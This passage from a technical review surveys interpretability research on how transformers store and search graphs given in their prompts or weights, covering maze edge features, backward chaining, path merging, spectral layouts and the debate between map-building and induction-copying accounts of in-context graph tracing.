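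Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to find the directions that encode these connections. This is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from a large set (here four times as many as the vector has dimensions). It learns the features without labels, so researchers don't have to guess in advance how the model divides up the maze. Terry has one feature for each connection, while Stan has two, one specific to that connection and one that is active for all connections. Spies and colleagues suspect this is why single probe directions had failed in models like Stan. When they replaced a head's output with its average over mazes without a given connection, the feature for that connection weakened, which confirms that the heads write it.

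These models store an edge list at the semicolons, with one entry per connection. The whole-maze vector at the end of the prompt is a separate finding, and the edits described next don't test it.

### Adding and removing connections

Spies and colleagues edited the list by switching features on or off. To add a connection, they set its feature to a high value at every semicolon, since a connection missing from the prompt has no semicolon of its own. To remove one, they set its feature to zero everywhere. They tried 200 mazes for each connection and counted an edit as successful if the model then wrote the correct path for the altered maze. In one case they added a connection between cells (1,2) and (1,3), and Terry's path changed as though the wall between them were gone.

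Adding connections worked better than removing them. In Stan, additions succeeded in 35% of cases and removals never did. But a removal test has to start from a maze with one more connection than usual, and Stan can't solve mazes whose lists are longer than those it was trained on, so it failed before the edit could make any difference. The evidence for a real asymmetry comes from Terry, where additions also worked more reliably.

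Spies and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on the presence of connections than on their absence. This would make sense for an edge list, where a wall is a missing entry. One extra entry is then enough to open a route, and nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

Redundancy might also explain the asymmetry. Switching off a feature after the first layer leaves the names of the two cells in the prompt, where later layers can still read them. A second copy of the removed connection may then remain, like the duplicated facts in Jiang's experiments. Repeating the removal at every layer, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board, could test this.

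Stan sometimes handled an extra connection when it was added through the activations, even though the same connection in the prompt would have made the list too long. So at least part of Stan's trouble with long lists comes from how it encodes positions, and its path-finding can handle more connections than its input can.

### One step back per layer

These edits show that the stored connections affect the path, but they don't show how the model finds it. Nearby connections alone are not enough to find the path. In *One Model, Two Roles* (2026), a recurrent transformer found the exact solution to only 1.6% of mazes when it could attend only to nearby cells in one of its two roles.

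The easiest way to find a path from the root of a tree to a goal is to work backward from the goal, because every node except the root has exactly one parent, while paths from the root can fork at every node. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) showed that a transformer can learn to work backward in this way. Their model had six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. They trained it on 150,000 random binary trees of 16 nodes each. The prompt listed the edges and named a goal and the root, and the model had to write the path from the root to the goal. It was right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

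The first layer does much the same as in the maze models. For every edge, it copies the parent's name to the child's position. A linear probe at that position recovered the full edge with an F1 score of 1.00, up from 0.11 before this layer. The layer also copies the goal to the final position, where the model makes its prediction.

Each later layer can then climb one edge. Suppose the final position holds node I. An attention head attends to the position that stores the edge H–I, where I is the child, and copies H to the final position. The next layer does the same with H. Brinkmann and colleagues call this process backward chaining and the heads that perform it deduction heads. A deduction head retrieves what came before the current token in an earlier occurrence, whereas an induction head predicts what came after it. With *L* layers, the model can climb *L* − 1 edges.

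If this is right, the head in layer ℓ should contribute only the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues took pairs of different trees that share that node and replaced the head's output on one tree with its output on the other. They measured how much of the model's performance survived as

(*L*<sub>scrubbed</sub> − *L*<sub>random</sub>) / (*L*<sub>model</sub> − *L*<sub>random</sub>)

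where each *L* is now a loss, a measure of prediction error: with the replacement, for uniform guessing and for the intact model. The result was close to 100% for paths of up to five edges. This method, causal scrubbing, is a harder test than simply removing the head, because performance would fall if the model also relied on anything else in the head's output.

Now consider a path of eight edges:

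A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H → I

The model is at A, the goal is I, and the correct next node is B. The first layer prepares the edges, and the other five move up one edge each from I, through H, G, F and E, to D. No layers remain to cover the last two edges to B.

In such cases, the model also uses tokens whose content it no longer needs, such as punctuation, as scratch space, and starts climbing from other nodes there at the same time. After four layers, for instance, the final position might hold the chain from I up to F, while a scratch token holds the chain from F up to C. Merging the two covers three edges in one step. A probe recovered these partial chains with an F1 score of about 0.93. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at the scratch tokens with those from other trees, predictions for paths of up to four edges didn't change. The effect was minimal at five edges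 and significant on longer paths.

The partial chains don't account for all of the model's success on long paths, because it also has a cruder fallback. In the last two layers, each edge lowers the score of its child and raises the score of its parent, except for edges leaving the current node, which the heads ignore. For most nodes with both a parent and children, the two effects roughly cancel. Leaves have no children to raise their scores, so their scores only fall. The current node's children aren't lowered, so those with children of their own end up with higher scores. If the goal is still several edges away, the next node can't be a leaf, so favoring these nodes is a sensible guess. It works especially well on long paths, because a 16-node tree with a long path has few forks.

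This is among the most complete accounts of how a transformer searches a graph, but two choices made the analysis easier. Each node had separate tokens for its roles as parent and child, and the analysis covered only prompts that list edges from the leaves up to the root. Preliminary observations suggest that the model does something similar with other edge orders.

### Doubling the reach with every layer

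In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) found a procedure that covers long distances in fewer layers. They trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles, in which a node can have several parents. Each model received a list of edges, a start node and a goal node, and had to output the next node on a path from start to goal. Unlike most language models, these could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

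In this procedure, which they call path merging, the position of every node holds a set of other nodes that are reachable from it. In each layer, a node's position attends to that of a node at the edge of its own set and takes over that node's set too. If A's set extends to C and C's set extends to E, one merge extends A's set to E. Since this happens for all nodes at once, the distance covered can double with every layer. (A model could equally store the nodes from which each node is reachable.)

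The table follows both procedures along the eight-edge path, assuming that the first layer only joins the two ends of each edge.

| After layer | Backward chaining from I has reached | A's set extends to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | B |
| 2 | H | C |
| 3 | G | E |
| 4 | F | I |
| 5 | E | |
| 6 | D | |
| 7 | C | |
| 8 | B | |

After ℓ layers, backward chaining has covered ℓ − 1 edges, while merging has covered up to 2<sup>ℓ−1</sup>. Merging needs at least four layers here because the model still has to pick out B as the first step.

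Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a transformer with *k* layers, for any *k* of at least three, can check before each move whether a neighbour leads to the goal along a path of at most 1 + 2<sup>*k*−3</sup> edges. This limit is five edges for five layers and nine for six, so a model as deep as that of Brinkmann and colleagues could find B by merging alone. However, the proof constructs the weights by hand and doesn't show that training would find them.

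Saparov and colleagues looked for merging in models that had learned it from data. For each input, they changed attention weights one at a time to see which ones mattered. They then altered the node names and positions in the input to find what information each important attention step used. They counted an input as explained only if an unbroken chain of merges connected every node on the path to the final prediction. Almost all inputs met this criterion in the trained models that solved the task well. The method did not find the algorithm in an untrained model.

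The trained models often merged smaller sets than they could have. They had more layers than they needed for the paths in their training data, so training didn't require them to use each layer fully. This may explain why a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 steps but no more.

### Comparing distances

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths with 99.42% accuracy, although two layers leave little room for either procedure. The graphs had up to ten nodes and could contain cycles, and their edges could be followed in both directions. One-layer models could not learn the task.

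In these prompts, a marker follows each edge, like the semicolon in the mazes. After the first layer, the vectors at these markers appear to encode the edges. Cohen and colleagues propose that the model arranges these vectors so that the distances between them approximate distances in the graph. The model could then choose a route by comparing distances, without tracing the route step by step.

The arrangement they have in mind comes from spectral graph theory. One first builds the line graph, which has a node for each edge of the original graph and joins two of these nodes if their edges share an end. Each node *i* of the line graph then gets a number *x*<sub>i</sub>, such that neighbours have similar numbers. The quantity to keep small is

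*x*<sup>T</sup>(*D* − *M*)*x* = Σ (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>j</sub>)²

where *M* is the adjacency matrix of the line graph, *D* has the number of neighbours of each node on its diagonal, and the sum runs over neighbouring pairs. This is the Dirichlet energy in one dimension. Apart from the useless solution in which all the numbers are equal, the best ones are the eigenvectors of *D* − *M* with the smallest eigenvalues above zero, and a few of them together give each edge a position in space. Cohen and colleagues use a version that corrects for differences in the number of neighbours.

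In the second layer, they found heads that attend to the edges at the current node and others that attend to the edges at the target. These observations led them to an algorithm they call Spectral Line Navigation. It measures the distance from every edge at the current node to every edge at the target, follows the edge with the smallest distance, and repeats this at the next node. The algorithm found 99.32% of the shortest paths when run without a neural network.

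Distances between the model's edge vectors closely matched the spectral ones, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.93, but many other arrangements would also place neighbouring edges close together. The similar accuracies are also weak evidence that the model uses the spectral algorithm, because two methods that are almost always right must agree on most paths however they work. The algorithm's score is also somewhat inflated, because one eigenvector was enough for only about 80% of graphs and Cohen and colleagues used more for the rest. Checking whether the model and the algorithm make the same mistakes would be more informative.

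The results matched one prediction, that the spectral arrangement needs about as many dimensions as the graph has edges. A ten-node graph can have 45 edges, and models with 64 dimensions learned the task while a model with 32 failed. When graphs had at most 25 edges, 32 dimensions were enough, but not when they had up to 35. However, any scheme that gives each edge its own direction would probably have a similar limit. Accuracy on paths of three, four and more nodes also rose at the same time during training, which fits a comparison of distances better than a search learned one step at a time.

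The evidence for the spectral method is weaker than that for backward chaining, because Cohen and colleagues did not test whether editing the edge vectors changes the route. In both methods, as in the maze models, the first layer gathers each listed edge in one place.

### Larger graphs and training data

A transformer can have enough layers for a search and still fail to learn it. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on graphs of increasing size, with 14 random starting points for each size. The share of runs that learned the task fell close to zero as the graphs grew. Doubling the search distance in every layer would cover 128 edges in eight layers, so a lack of depth is an unlikely reason for the failures. Making the models larger didn't reliably help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models reached a mediocre solution sooner, but model size had no clear relation to how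 much training they needed to find a good one.

Writing out the intermediate steps makes the task easier, because the model no longer has to do the whole search before writing its first word. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that writes out each step as it traces a path through a tree from goal to root. In a general graph, the model also has to avoid nodes it has already visited and turn back at dead ends, as in depth-first search. Saparov and colleagues found that three layers were enough to learn depth-first search at every graph size they tried, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew, and larger models again had no clear advantage.

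Ma and Sojoudi are more optimistic about depth-first search. In their two-layer construction, the first layer copies information from the preceding token, so each edge is stored in one place. In the second layer, one head gives a score to children that the search has not yet visited, and another gives a lower score to the step back, so the model turns back only at a dead end. They also prove that training can produce this behaviour. In an experiment, they trained a model on a single 16-node graph whose nodes they renamed at random, and the model then made valid moves in about 64,000 search states from 300 other random graphs.

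The proof covers much more favourable conditions than Saparov and colleagues' experiments. Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer and part of the second in advance, choose starting weights to suit the task, and use graphs that all have the same number of nodes. Saparov and colleagues trained the entire network. The two results are compatible if the difficulty lies in finding the parts that Ma and Sojoudi supply.

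Training data matters at least as much as the size of the graph. In ordinary random graphs the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a model that Saparov and colleagues trained on such graphs did poorly even when the goal was five steps away. Another model with the same architecture and the same number of training examples, 883 million, performed almost perfectly after training on graphs in which all search depths were equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work.

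Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, explain how data can favour a shortcut. In their task, the model decides for every pair of nodes whether a path connects them. A two-layer transformer learned this almost perfectly on random graphs of 20 nodes. But on test graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, or of two separate groups in which every node is directly linked to every other, it got almost none of the graphs completely right.

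The model had learned to count neighbours. In a random graph, two nodes with many neighbours are usually connected. In the two separate groups, every node has many neighbours but cannot reach half of the other nodes. In a chain, nodes with only one or two neighbours are connected over long distances.

A correct method exists within the same architecture. Let *M* now be the adjacency matrix of the graph itself, with ones added on the diagonal. The entry of *M*<sup>k</sup> for two nodes counts the walks of *k* steps between them, including walks that pause at a node, so it is positive exactly when the nodes are at most *k* edges apart. Ye and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer that starts from the table *h* = [*I*, *M*], where *I* is the identity matrix, and in each layer appends

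(1/*n*) ReLU(*h* *W* *h*<sup>T</sup>) *h*

Here *n* is the number of nodes, *W* holds the weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If *W* is the identity, then *h* *h*<sup>T</sup> is *I* + *M*², and multiplying by *h* once more gives powers of up to *M*³. The next layer multiplies three such terms and reaches *M*<sup>9</sup>, so a model with *L* layers can recognise connections over distances of up to 3<sup>L</sup> edges. Two layers are enough to establish that A and I are connected in the eight-edge path, although in this task the model doesn't have to give the route, and it doesn't have to gather the edges first because its input is a matrix.

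Ye and colleagues also prove that 3<sup>L</sup> is the limit for models of this kind with non-negative weights. Trained models stayed within this limit even when their weights could be negative. They were at least 99% accurate only up to nine edges with two layers and 27 with three.

The limit determines which method training favours. When all connected pairs are within reach, the correct method can identify them, so training suppresses counting neighbours, which only adds errors on graphs with separate parts. If many connected pairs are too far apart, the correct method misses them, so training rewards counting neighbours to guess that they are connected. When Ye and colleagues removed graphs with distances above nine from the training data, an ordinary two-layer transformer learned a solution that also worked on separate chains.

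Ye and colleagues found that training distances can also be too short, which helps reconcile their results with the advice from Saparov and colleagues, whose models needed more long searches. A one-layer model, whose limit is three, generalised best after training on distances of up to three. With a maximum of two it failed on longer chains, and with four it struggled to learn the correct method. Training graphs apparently need to be hard enough that shortcuts fail, but no harder than the model's depth allows.

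### From specialists to general language models

These specialist models show that a transformer can read a new graph from its prompt, store the edges and search them. They don't show which of these procedures, if any, a general language model would use. Even among the specialist models, the procedure seems to depend on the number of layers, the type of graph and the training data. A general language model also has to handle names split into several tokens and edges written in many formats, and little in its training favours specialising in this task.

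In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used graphs with a central start node and several arms of equal length, with the goal at the end of one arm. The model had to name the first node on that arm without writing out any reasoning. All the arms look the same from the centre, so the model has to follow one of them along its whole length to succeed.

| Model | Greatest length solved |
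|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch (1.6 million parameters) | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 |

These figures are generous, since Xu and colleagues counted a length as solved if a model did detectably better than chance with any number of arms. Newer models may well get further. The limits also apply to discovering the procedure from one length at a time, without beginning with easy cases and building on them, as the models of Saparov and colleagues could. Once a model had found a procedure, it could extend it to lengths of up to eight, including some that it had failed to learn directly. When Xu and colleagues taught a model to write out the path from the goal backwards, it solved arms of length 20 after 20 training updates.

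The mistakes suggest backward chaining. On arms longer than those it had trained on, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B usually chose the correct arm but named a node too far along it. These answers made up 95% of its errors. A model that works backward from the goal and runs out of layers would make this mistake, answering D instead of B. When the small transformer solved a task with three or more arms, its attention also concentrated on the path between the goal and the start. Xu and colleagues did not examine the activations of the larger models, so the evidence for those models is indirect.

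For general models without special training there is mostly behavioural evidence. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave four commercial models from 2025 mazes in nearly the same format as Ivanitskiy and colleagues used, and also as grids drawn with text characters. When it reasoned step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of five-by-five mazes from the list and 34% from the drawing. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 78% from the list with written reasoning and almost none without it. Accuracy fell as the mazes grew. (The mazes could contain loops, and only an exact match with the reference path counted, so some scores may be too low.)

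Li, Zhu and colleagues conclude that language models lack robust spatial world models, because a model with a real map should do equally well with a list of connections and a drawing. But the list states every connection, while the drawing requires the model to work out the connections from the positions of characters in different rows before it can search. A model could fail at that step and still build and search a good map from a list.

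## The view that context reshapes a language model's representations

Park and colleagues designed graph tracing to find out whether a general language model builds a map of a graph that it knows only from its prompt. They placed 16 unrelated words at random on a four-by-four grid, for example like this:

```
apple   rock    sun     milk
phone   car     bird    opera
sand    egg     math    box
plane   code    mango   house
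```

A random walk on this grid might begin "car bird math egg car rock apple phone". Park and colleagues gave walks of up to 1,400 words to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 32 layers, and examined its next-word predictions. If the walk is at "car", the valid next words are "rock", "phone", "bird" and "egg", and accuracy is the total probability the model gives to these four. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* reports a replication in which accuracy reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words. Other papers have since used the task as a test, including *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which covers models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters.

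### How the grid appears

To see how the model represents each word, Park and colleagues averaged the residual stream over all occurrences of the word in the last 50 tokens. This gave 16 vectors, each with thousands of dimensions. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the perpendicular direction along which they differ most, and so on. The first two components give each word a position on a two-dimensional plot.

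As the walk grew from 200 to 1,400 words, the points at layer 26 formed a recognisable grid, somewhat squeezed at the edges. PCA receives no information about the graph, so it can't learn the grid from labels as a flexible probe might. PCA can still be misleading, because two components show only a small part of the activations.

The result also held for other graphs and models. Park and colleagues arranged ten fruits and vegetables in a ring and gave the model random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk, and the ring still appeared in its representations. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but by about layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, as in the graph. Results were similar for a honeycomb of 30 words and for four other Llama and Gemma models. Lepori and colleagues also found that representations generally fit the graph better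 as the text gets longer, although for some combinations of model and graph the fit appears early and then gets worse.

### What comes first

The Dirichlet energy of the word vectors reached its lowest point shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions. They write that the change in the word vectors "allows the model to perform well" at graph tracing. This is a causal claim, and the order of events is only weak evidence for it. Both changes could result from the same attention heads as more text accumulates, as the copying account holds.

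Park and colleagues did consider a simple form of copying. Suppose a model always succeeds once it has seen the current word before, and always fails otherwise. If words appear at random, its expected accuracy on a graph of *n* nodes after *l* words is

1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)<sup>*l*</sup>

On a ring of 50 nodes, a model that copies perfectly after one sighting would reach 64% accuracy after 50 words and 87% after 100. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly and then suddenly faster, which didn't match the curve for a model that needs two sightings either. On large honeycombs, its accuracy was generally below both curves. These results rule out perfect copying after one or two sightings, but a model that copies imperfectly or needs more examples would also fall below the curves.

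The point where accuracy starts to rise faster comes later for larger graphs, following a power law in graph size. Park and colleagues suggest an analogy with percolation, in which one adds edges to a set of nodes until most of the nodes suddenly join into one large piece. Early in the text, the edges seen so far may form several separate pieces, and nothing determines how these pieces lie relative to one another. Park and colleagues call the analogy loose and estimate that a proper test would need graphs that differ in size by a factor of at least 100.

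They also tested whether the layout affects the predictions. They took the activation at the last word and changed only its first two or three principal components to match the average for another word, as if moving the walk to another node. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new node.

| Edit | Ring | Grid | Honeycomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% | 7% |
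| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |
| Two components | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| Three components | 77% | 68% | 42% |

So these components do affect the output, though Park and colleagues call the test rudimentary and its explanation incomplete. The test also doesn't show that the model finds neighbours by their distance on the map. Each word has its own position on the map, so the edit makes the last word's representation more like the target word's. A model that only retrieves what followed the target word earlier could respond the same way.

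### Words that already have an order

Language models already represent the days of the week in a circle. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days onto a new ring and gave the model pairs of days that were neighbours on it. The first two principal components still showed the usual order of the week, while the third and fourth showed the new ring. The energy for the new graph decreased mainly in those two components.

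The model's predictions followed the calendar at first. This tendency weakened quickly, then more slowly, as the predictions came to follow the new order. The context therefore added a second arrangement without erasing the first, and the model could follow the new one even though it accounted for less of the variation between the vectors.

A model may also be able to represent two new graphs at once. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a text that switched between walks on a grid and walks on a ring, with the same 16 words in both. When walks on each graph made up half the text, PCA plots showed both graphs, in perpendicular subspaces. The evidence is mostly visual. The ring's normalised energy rose from 0.785 in a short context to 0.828 in a long one, although it should fall if neighbours move closer together.

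### The comparison with energy minimisation

Park and colleagues propose that the model internally runs an energy minimisation process to find the right structure. Their formal hypothesis is only that the energy of the word vectors falls as the context grows. Any process that draws neighbours together would satisfy this hypothesis, whether or not the model is searching for a structure.

The hypothesis does help to explain the shape of the plots. It relies on the graph's Laplacian, the matrix *D* − *M* from the spectral method for shortest paths, built here from the graph itself instead of its line graph. Suppose each node of the four-node ring A–B–C–D has a number. The Laplacian replaces the number at A with twice that number minus the numbers at B and D, and does the same at the other nodes. For a few patterns of numbers, called eigenvectors, the Laplacian only multiplies the whole pattern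 by a constant, called the eigenvalue.

| Pattern | A | B | C | D | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Smooth | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

The eigenvalue is also the pattern's Dirichlet energy when the pattern is scaled to length 1. The two smooth patterns, used as coordinates, put A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1), C at (−1, 0) and D at (0, −1), which are the corners of a square in the order of the ring.

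Park and colleagues prove that if the vectors minimise the energy while staying spread out by set amounts along several directions, their first principal components are the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues, excluding the constant eigenvector. In Llama, the first two components had cosine similarities of about 0.95 with the predicted patterns for the grid, 0.94 and 0.93 for the ring, and about 0.75 for the honeycomb. The theorem describes the end state but does not explain why a transformer should reach it.

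### Repeated averaging

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) argue in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* that falling energy can't be the fundamental cause. A model could easily reach zero energy by giving every word the same vector, but the energy never falls that far, and the energy account doesn't explain why the model should lower it at all. Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original graph-tracing experiments.

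Their theory has two parts. As the text gets longer, the vectors for different occurrences of a word converge on one vector that depends only on the word. Then, from layer to layer, attention mixes the vectors of different words. If *z*<sub>x</sub> is the vector for word *x*, its new value is

*z*′<sub>x</sub> = *a* *z*<sub>x</sub> + *b* Σ<sub>y</sub> (*w*<sub>xy</sub>/*d*<sub>x</sub>) *z*<sub>y</sub> + *c*

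Here *a* is the share of attention that goes to the same word and *b* the share that goes to its neighbours in the graph. The weights *w*<sub>xy</sub> are zero for words that aren't neighbours, and dividing by their sum *d*<sub>x</sub> makes the second term an average. The rest of the attention contributes the same vector *c* to every word, so it doesn't affect the layout.

On the four-node ring, suppose *a* and *b* are both ½. In the first smooth pattern, A has the value 1 and its neighbours have 0, so A's new value is ½ and the whole pattern shrinks by half. In the alternating pattern, A has 1 and its neighbours have −1, so A's new value is 0 and the pattern disappears. Larger graphs have more patterns between these two. On a ring of ten, ten rounds of averaging shrink the smoothest patterns to 37% of their original size and the next smoothest to 1.4%. Even if the word vectors start out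 arbitrary, most of the remaining differences between them soon follow the broad shape of the graph.

Physicists and engineers call smooth patterns low-frequency, hence the "low-frequency bias" in the title. Yang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the other patterns become negligible relative to the smoothest ones as context and depth increase. The energy falls as the rough patterns fade, but it stays above zero because the smooth ones remain. In Llama, the total energy fell across layers while the energy in the two smoothest patterns rose, as the theory predicts.

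The theory also helps explain why the grid looks squeezed at the edges. Park and colleagues had pointed out that a random walk visits the middle more often. A word in the middle has four neighbours and a corner word has two, so the walk visits the middle word about twice as often. In the theory, attention gives more weight to words that occur more often, so the model averages over a reweighted version of the grid.

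Yang and colleagues also tested the model on a walk in which 1% of the steps jumped to a random word. With a long enough context, the model's predictions contained no such jumps. This fits the theory, but a model that predicted the most frequent successors of each word would also filter out rare jumps.

The weekdays fit less well. The calendar order puts many of the new neighbours far apart, so averaging over the new ring should suppress that order, yet it stayed in the first two components. The calendar pattern is strong to begin with, and Llama has only 32 layers, which may be too few rounds of averaging for the pattern to fade.

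The theory's main weakness is that it assumes the pattern of attention instead of deriving it, although Yang and colleagues found that the types of attention they assume account for over 70% of attention connections in a real model. The basic version of the theory also leaves out residual connections. The theory's neighbour attention is a generalisation of induction heads, so the theory is compatible with the copying account and weakens the case that the model searches for a map.

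### Graphs memorised in the weights

Similar layouts appear when a model memorises a graph during training. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch on the edges of one fixed graph. In each example, the model was given a node and had to predict one of its neighbours. The vectors the model learned for the nodes came to reflect distances across the whole graph, although no example covered more than one edge.

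This is surprising because a model can store edges more simply. In what Noroozizadeh and colleagues call associative memory, each node *u* has an arbitrary vector *v*<sub>u</sub>, and a separate matrix *W* records which nodes are joined. In geometric memory, the vectors themselves contain the relations:

associative: score(*u*, *t*) = *v*<sub>u</sub><sup>T</sup> *W* *v*<sub>t</sub>

geometric: score(*u*, *t*) = *v*<sub>u</sub> · *v*<sub>t</sub>

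The researchers ruled out several obvious explanations for the geometry. It appeared without any training on paths. When they froze the node vectors, the same architectures could store small graphs as a lookup table, so the geometry wasn't due to a lack of capacity. On a small graph, the lookup table formed after two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. For sparse graphs, the geometry doesn't save much space compared with a lookup table.

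The geometry seems to be useful. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested a model on a star-shaped graph like those of Xu and colleagues, where it again had to name the first node of an arm from its far end. They trained the model on all the edges and on the answers for 75% of the arms. On the other arms, it reached accuracies of up to 100%, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. When the graph is in the prompt instead, standard next-token training fails on this task even for tiny graphs. With geometric memory, the two ends of an arm have similar vectors, so the model can find the answer in one comparison without following every edge. When the researchers froze the node vectors, models failed to learn the task.

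To study where the geometry comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a much simpler network with one vector per node and no separate matrix for the edges. It learned the smoothest Laplacian patterns, and its layouts were cleaner than those of the transformers. The researchers suspect that transformers have the same bias toward these patterns but mix it with some associative memory. Why training produces this geometry rather than a lookup table is still an open question.

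Some of their models learned zigzag layouts instead, with neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together, like the alternating pattern on the ring. These layouts usually disappeared when the training data also joined each node to itself. This closely parallels the averaging theory, in which the alternating pattern on the ring would survive and the smooth ones would vanish if all attention went to neighbours and none to the word itself.

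Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that even facts without any larger structure can be stored this way. In their one-layer model, the vector for each subject is a sum of the vectors for its attributes, and a small MLP picks out the requested attribute. When they replaced the subject vectors to match new facts, the same MLP retrieved those facts without further training.

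Training and reading a prompt both seem to favour smooth patterns, so a layout that matches the Laplacian says little about how it arose.

### Different tasks, different geometry

Graph tracing is an unusual task, since every word in the text is both a question and an answer. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, compared it with ordinary text, question-and-answer examples and riddles, using the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-27B. They treated the activations at successive tokens as points on a path and measured how sharply it turns:

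angle = arccos( (*v*<sub>k+1</sub> · *v*<sub>k</sub>) / (‖*v*<sub>k+1</sub>‖ ‖*v*<sub>k</sub>‖) )

where *v*<sub>k</sub> is the step from token *k* to token *k* + 1. A straighter path may make the next activation easier to predict.

On a six-by-six grid, the paths in the middle layers became straighter as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, and the scores of valid next words also rose. Seeing the exact test sequence once earlier in the text made almost no difference, which Hosseini and colleagues take as a sign that the model doesn't rely on copying alone. But a model that copied one step at a time would also gain little from one more example, because the grid has only 120 possible steps and a walk of 1,024 words takes each one about eight times on average.

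A second experiment is harder to explain by exact copying. Each node of a hidden four-by-four grid had four words, and the walk showed one of them at random. Hosseini and colleagues left some pairs of words from neighbouring nodes out of the text. The model still favoured the missing words over words from non-neighbouring nodes, though less strongly than when it had seen the pairs. However, the four words at each node had similar meanings. If "rain" had followed one animal, the model might expect it after another because it already represents the two animals alike.

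The question-and-answer examples produced a different pattern. When the model had to name the capitals of countries, the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer became straighter with each example, while the path through the answers didn't change. In the riddles, the path through the answers became less straight. Hosseini and colleagues compare the model to a Swiss Army knife, with different mechanisms for different tasks. They didn't edit the activations, so they can't say whether the straighter paths help the model predict. A mechanism could also change without affecting this measure.

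*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes another kind of geometry, in tasks where the correct responses switch occasionally and the model has to infer which rules currently apply. When models succeeded, they represented the current rules similarly across different conditions, so a probe trained on some conditions also worked on others. Fine-tuning on sequences from such tasks, with text prediction as the only objective, strengthened this geometry and made successful inference more common.

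## The view that copying recent words explains the geometry

A model can make legal steps on a graph without having a map of it. Any word that has followed "car" in a random walk is a neighbour of "car", so repeating one of those words after "car" is always a legal step. Arditi starts from this observation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026), a reply to Park and colleagues, and treats the grid in the activations as a by-product of the copying.

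The copying takes two kinds of attention head, which together form an induction circuit. A previous-token head copies information from each position to the next. After "apple bird", for example, the vector at "bird" also records that "apple" came just before. When "apple" appears again, an induction head attends to positions with that record and raises the score of "bird" as the next word. If "house" has also followed "apple", the model can divide the probability between the two. With enough text, every word will have been followed by each of its neighbours.

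### Removing the heads

To find these heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Arditi gave the model a string of 32 random tokens twice in a row. In the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy, while a previous-token head attends one position back. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads on both behaviours, set the outputs of the top ones to zero and had the model trace a four-by-four grid.

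| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | just under 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Spreading the probability evenly over the 16 words would give about 0.19. Accuracy was lower without the induction heads but still rose as the text got longer. It levelled off without the previous-token heads, as one would expect if no position records what came before it.

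The grid was still visible in the PCA plot after the top 32 induction heads were removed, but not after the top 32 previous-token heads were removed. So an intact grid is not enough for good predictions. The model may still use the grid to make predictions, though, through the induction heads. Removing the previous-token heads can't settle whether it does, because that destroys both the grid and the copying.

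The list of induction heads may also include heads with other functions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* separates induction heads from function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt demonstrates. In its models, removing function-vector heads hurt learning from examples more than removing induction heads did. Arditi didn't separate the two, so the loss of copying may not explain all of the drop to 0.40.

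### A square from four unrelated vectors

A previous-token head adds information about one neighbour at a time. But the plots show each word's average representation over many occurrences, and over a long walk each neighbour comes before the word about equally often. The average therefore contains the word itself plus the mean of its neighbours.

The effect is easy to calculate for the ring A–B–C–D. If the four words start with perpendicular vectors of length 1, all pairs are equally far apart, with a squared distance of 2. The normalised energy is 8/12, or 0.67, which is the value for an arrangement that ignores the graph. We then add to each vector the mean of its two neighbours' vectors. Each row below gives a word's new vector in terms of the old ones.

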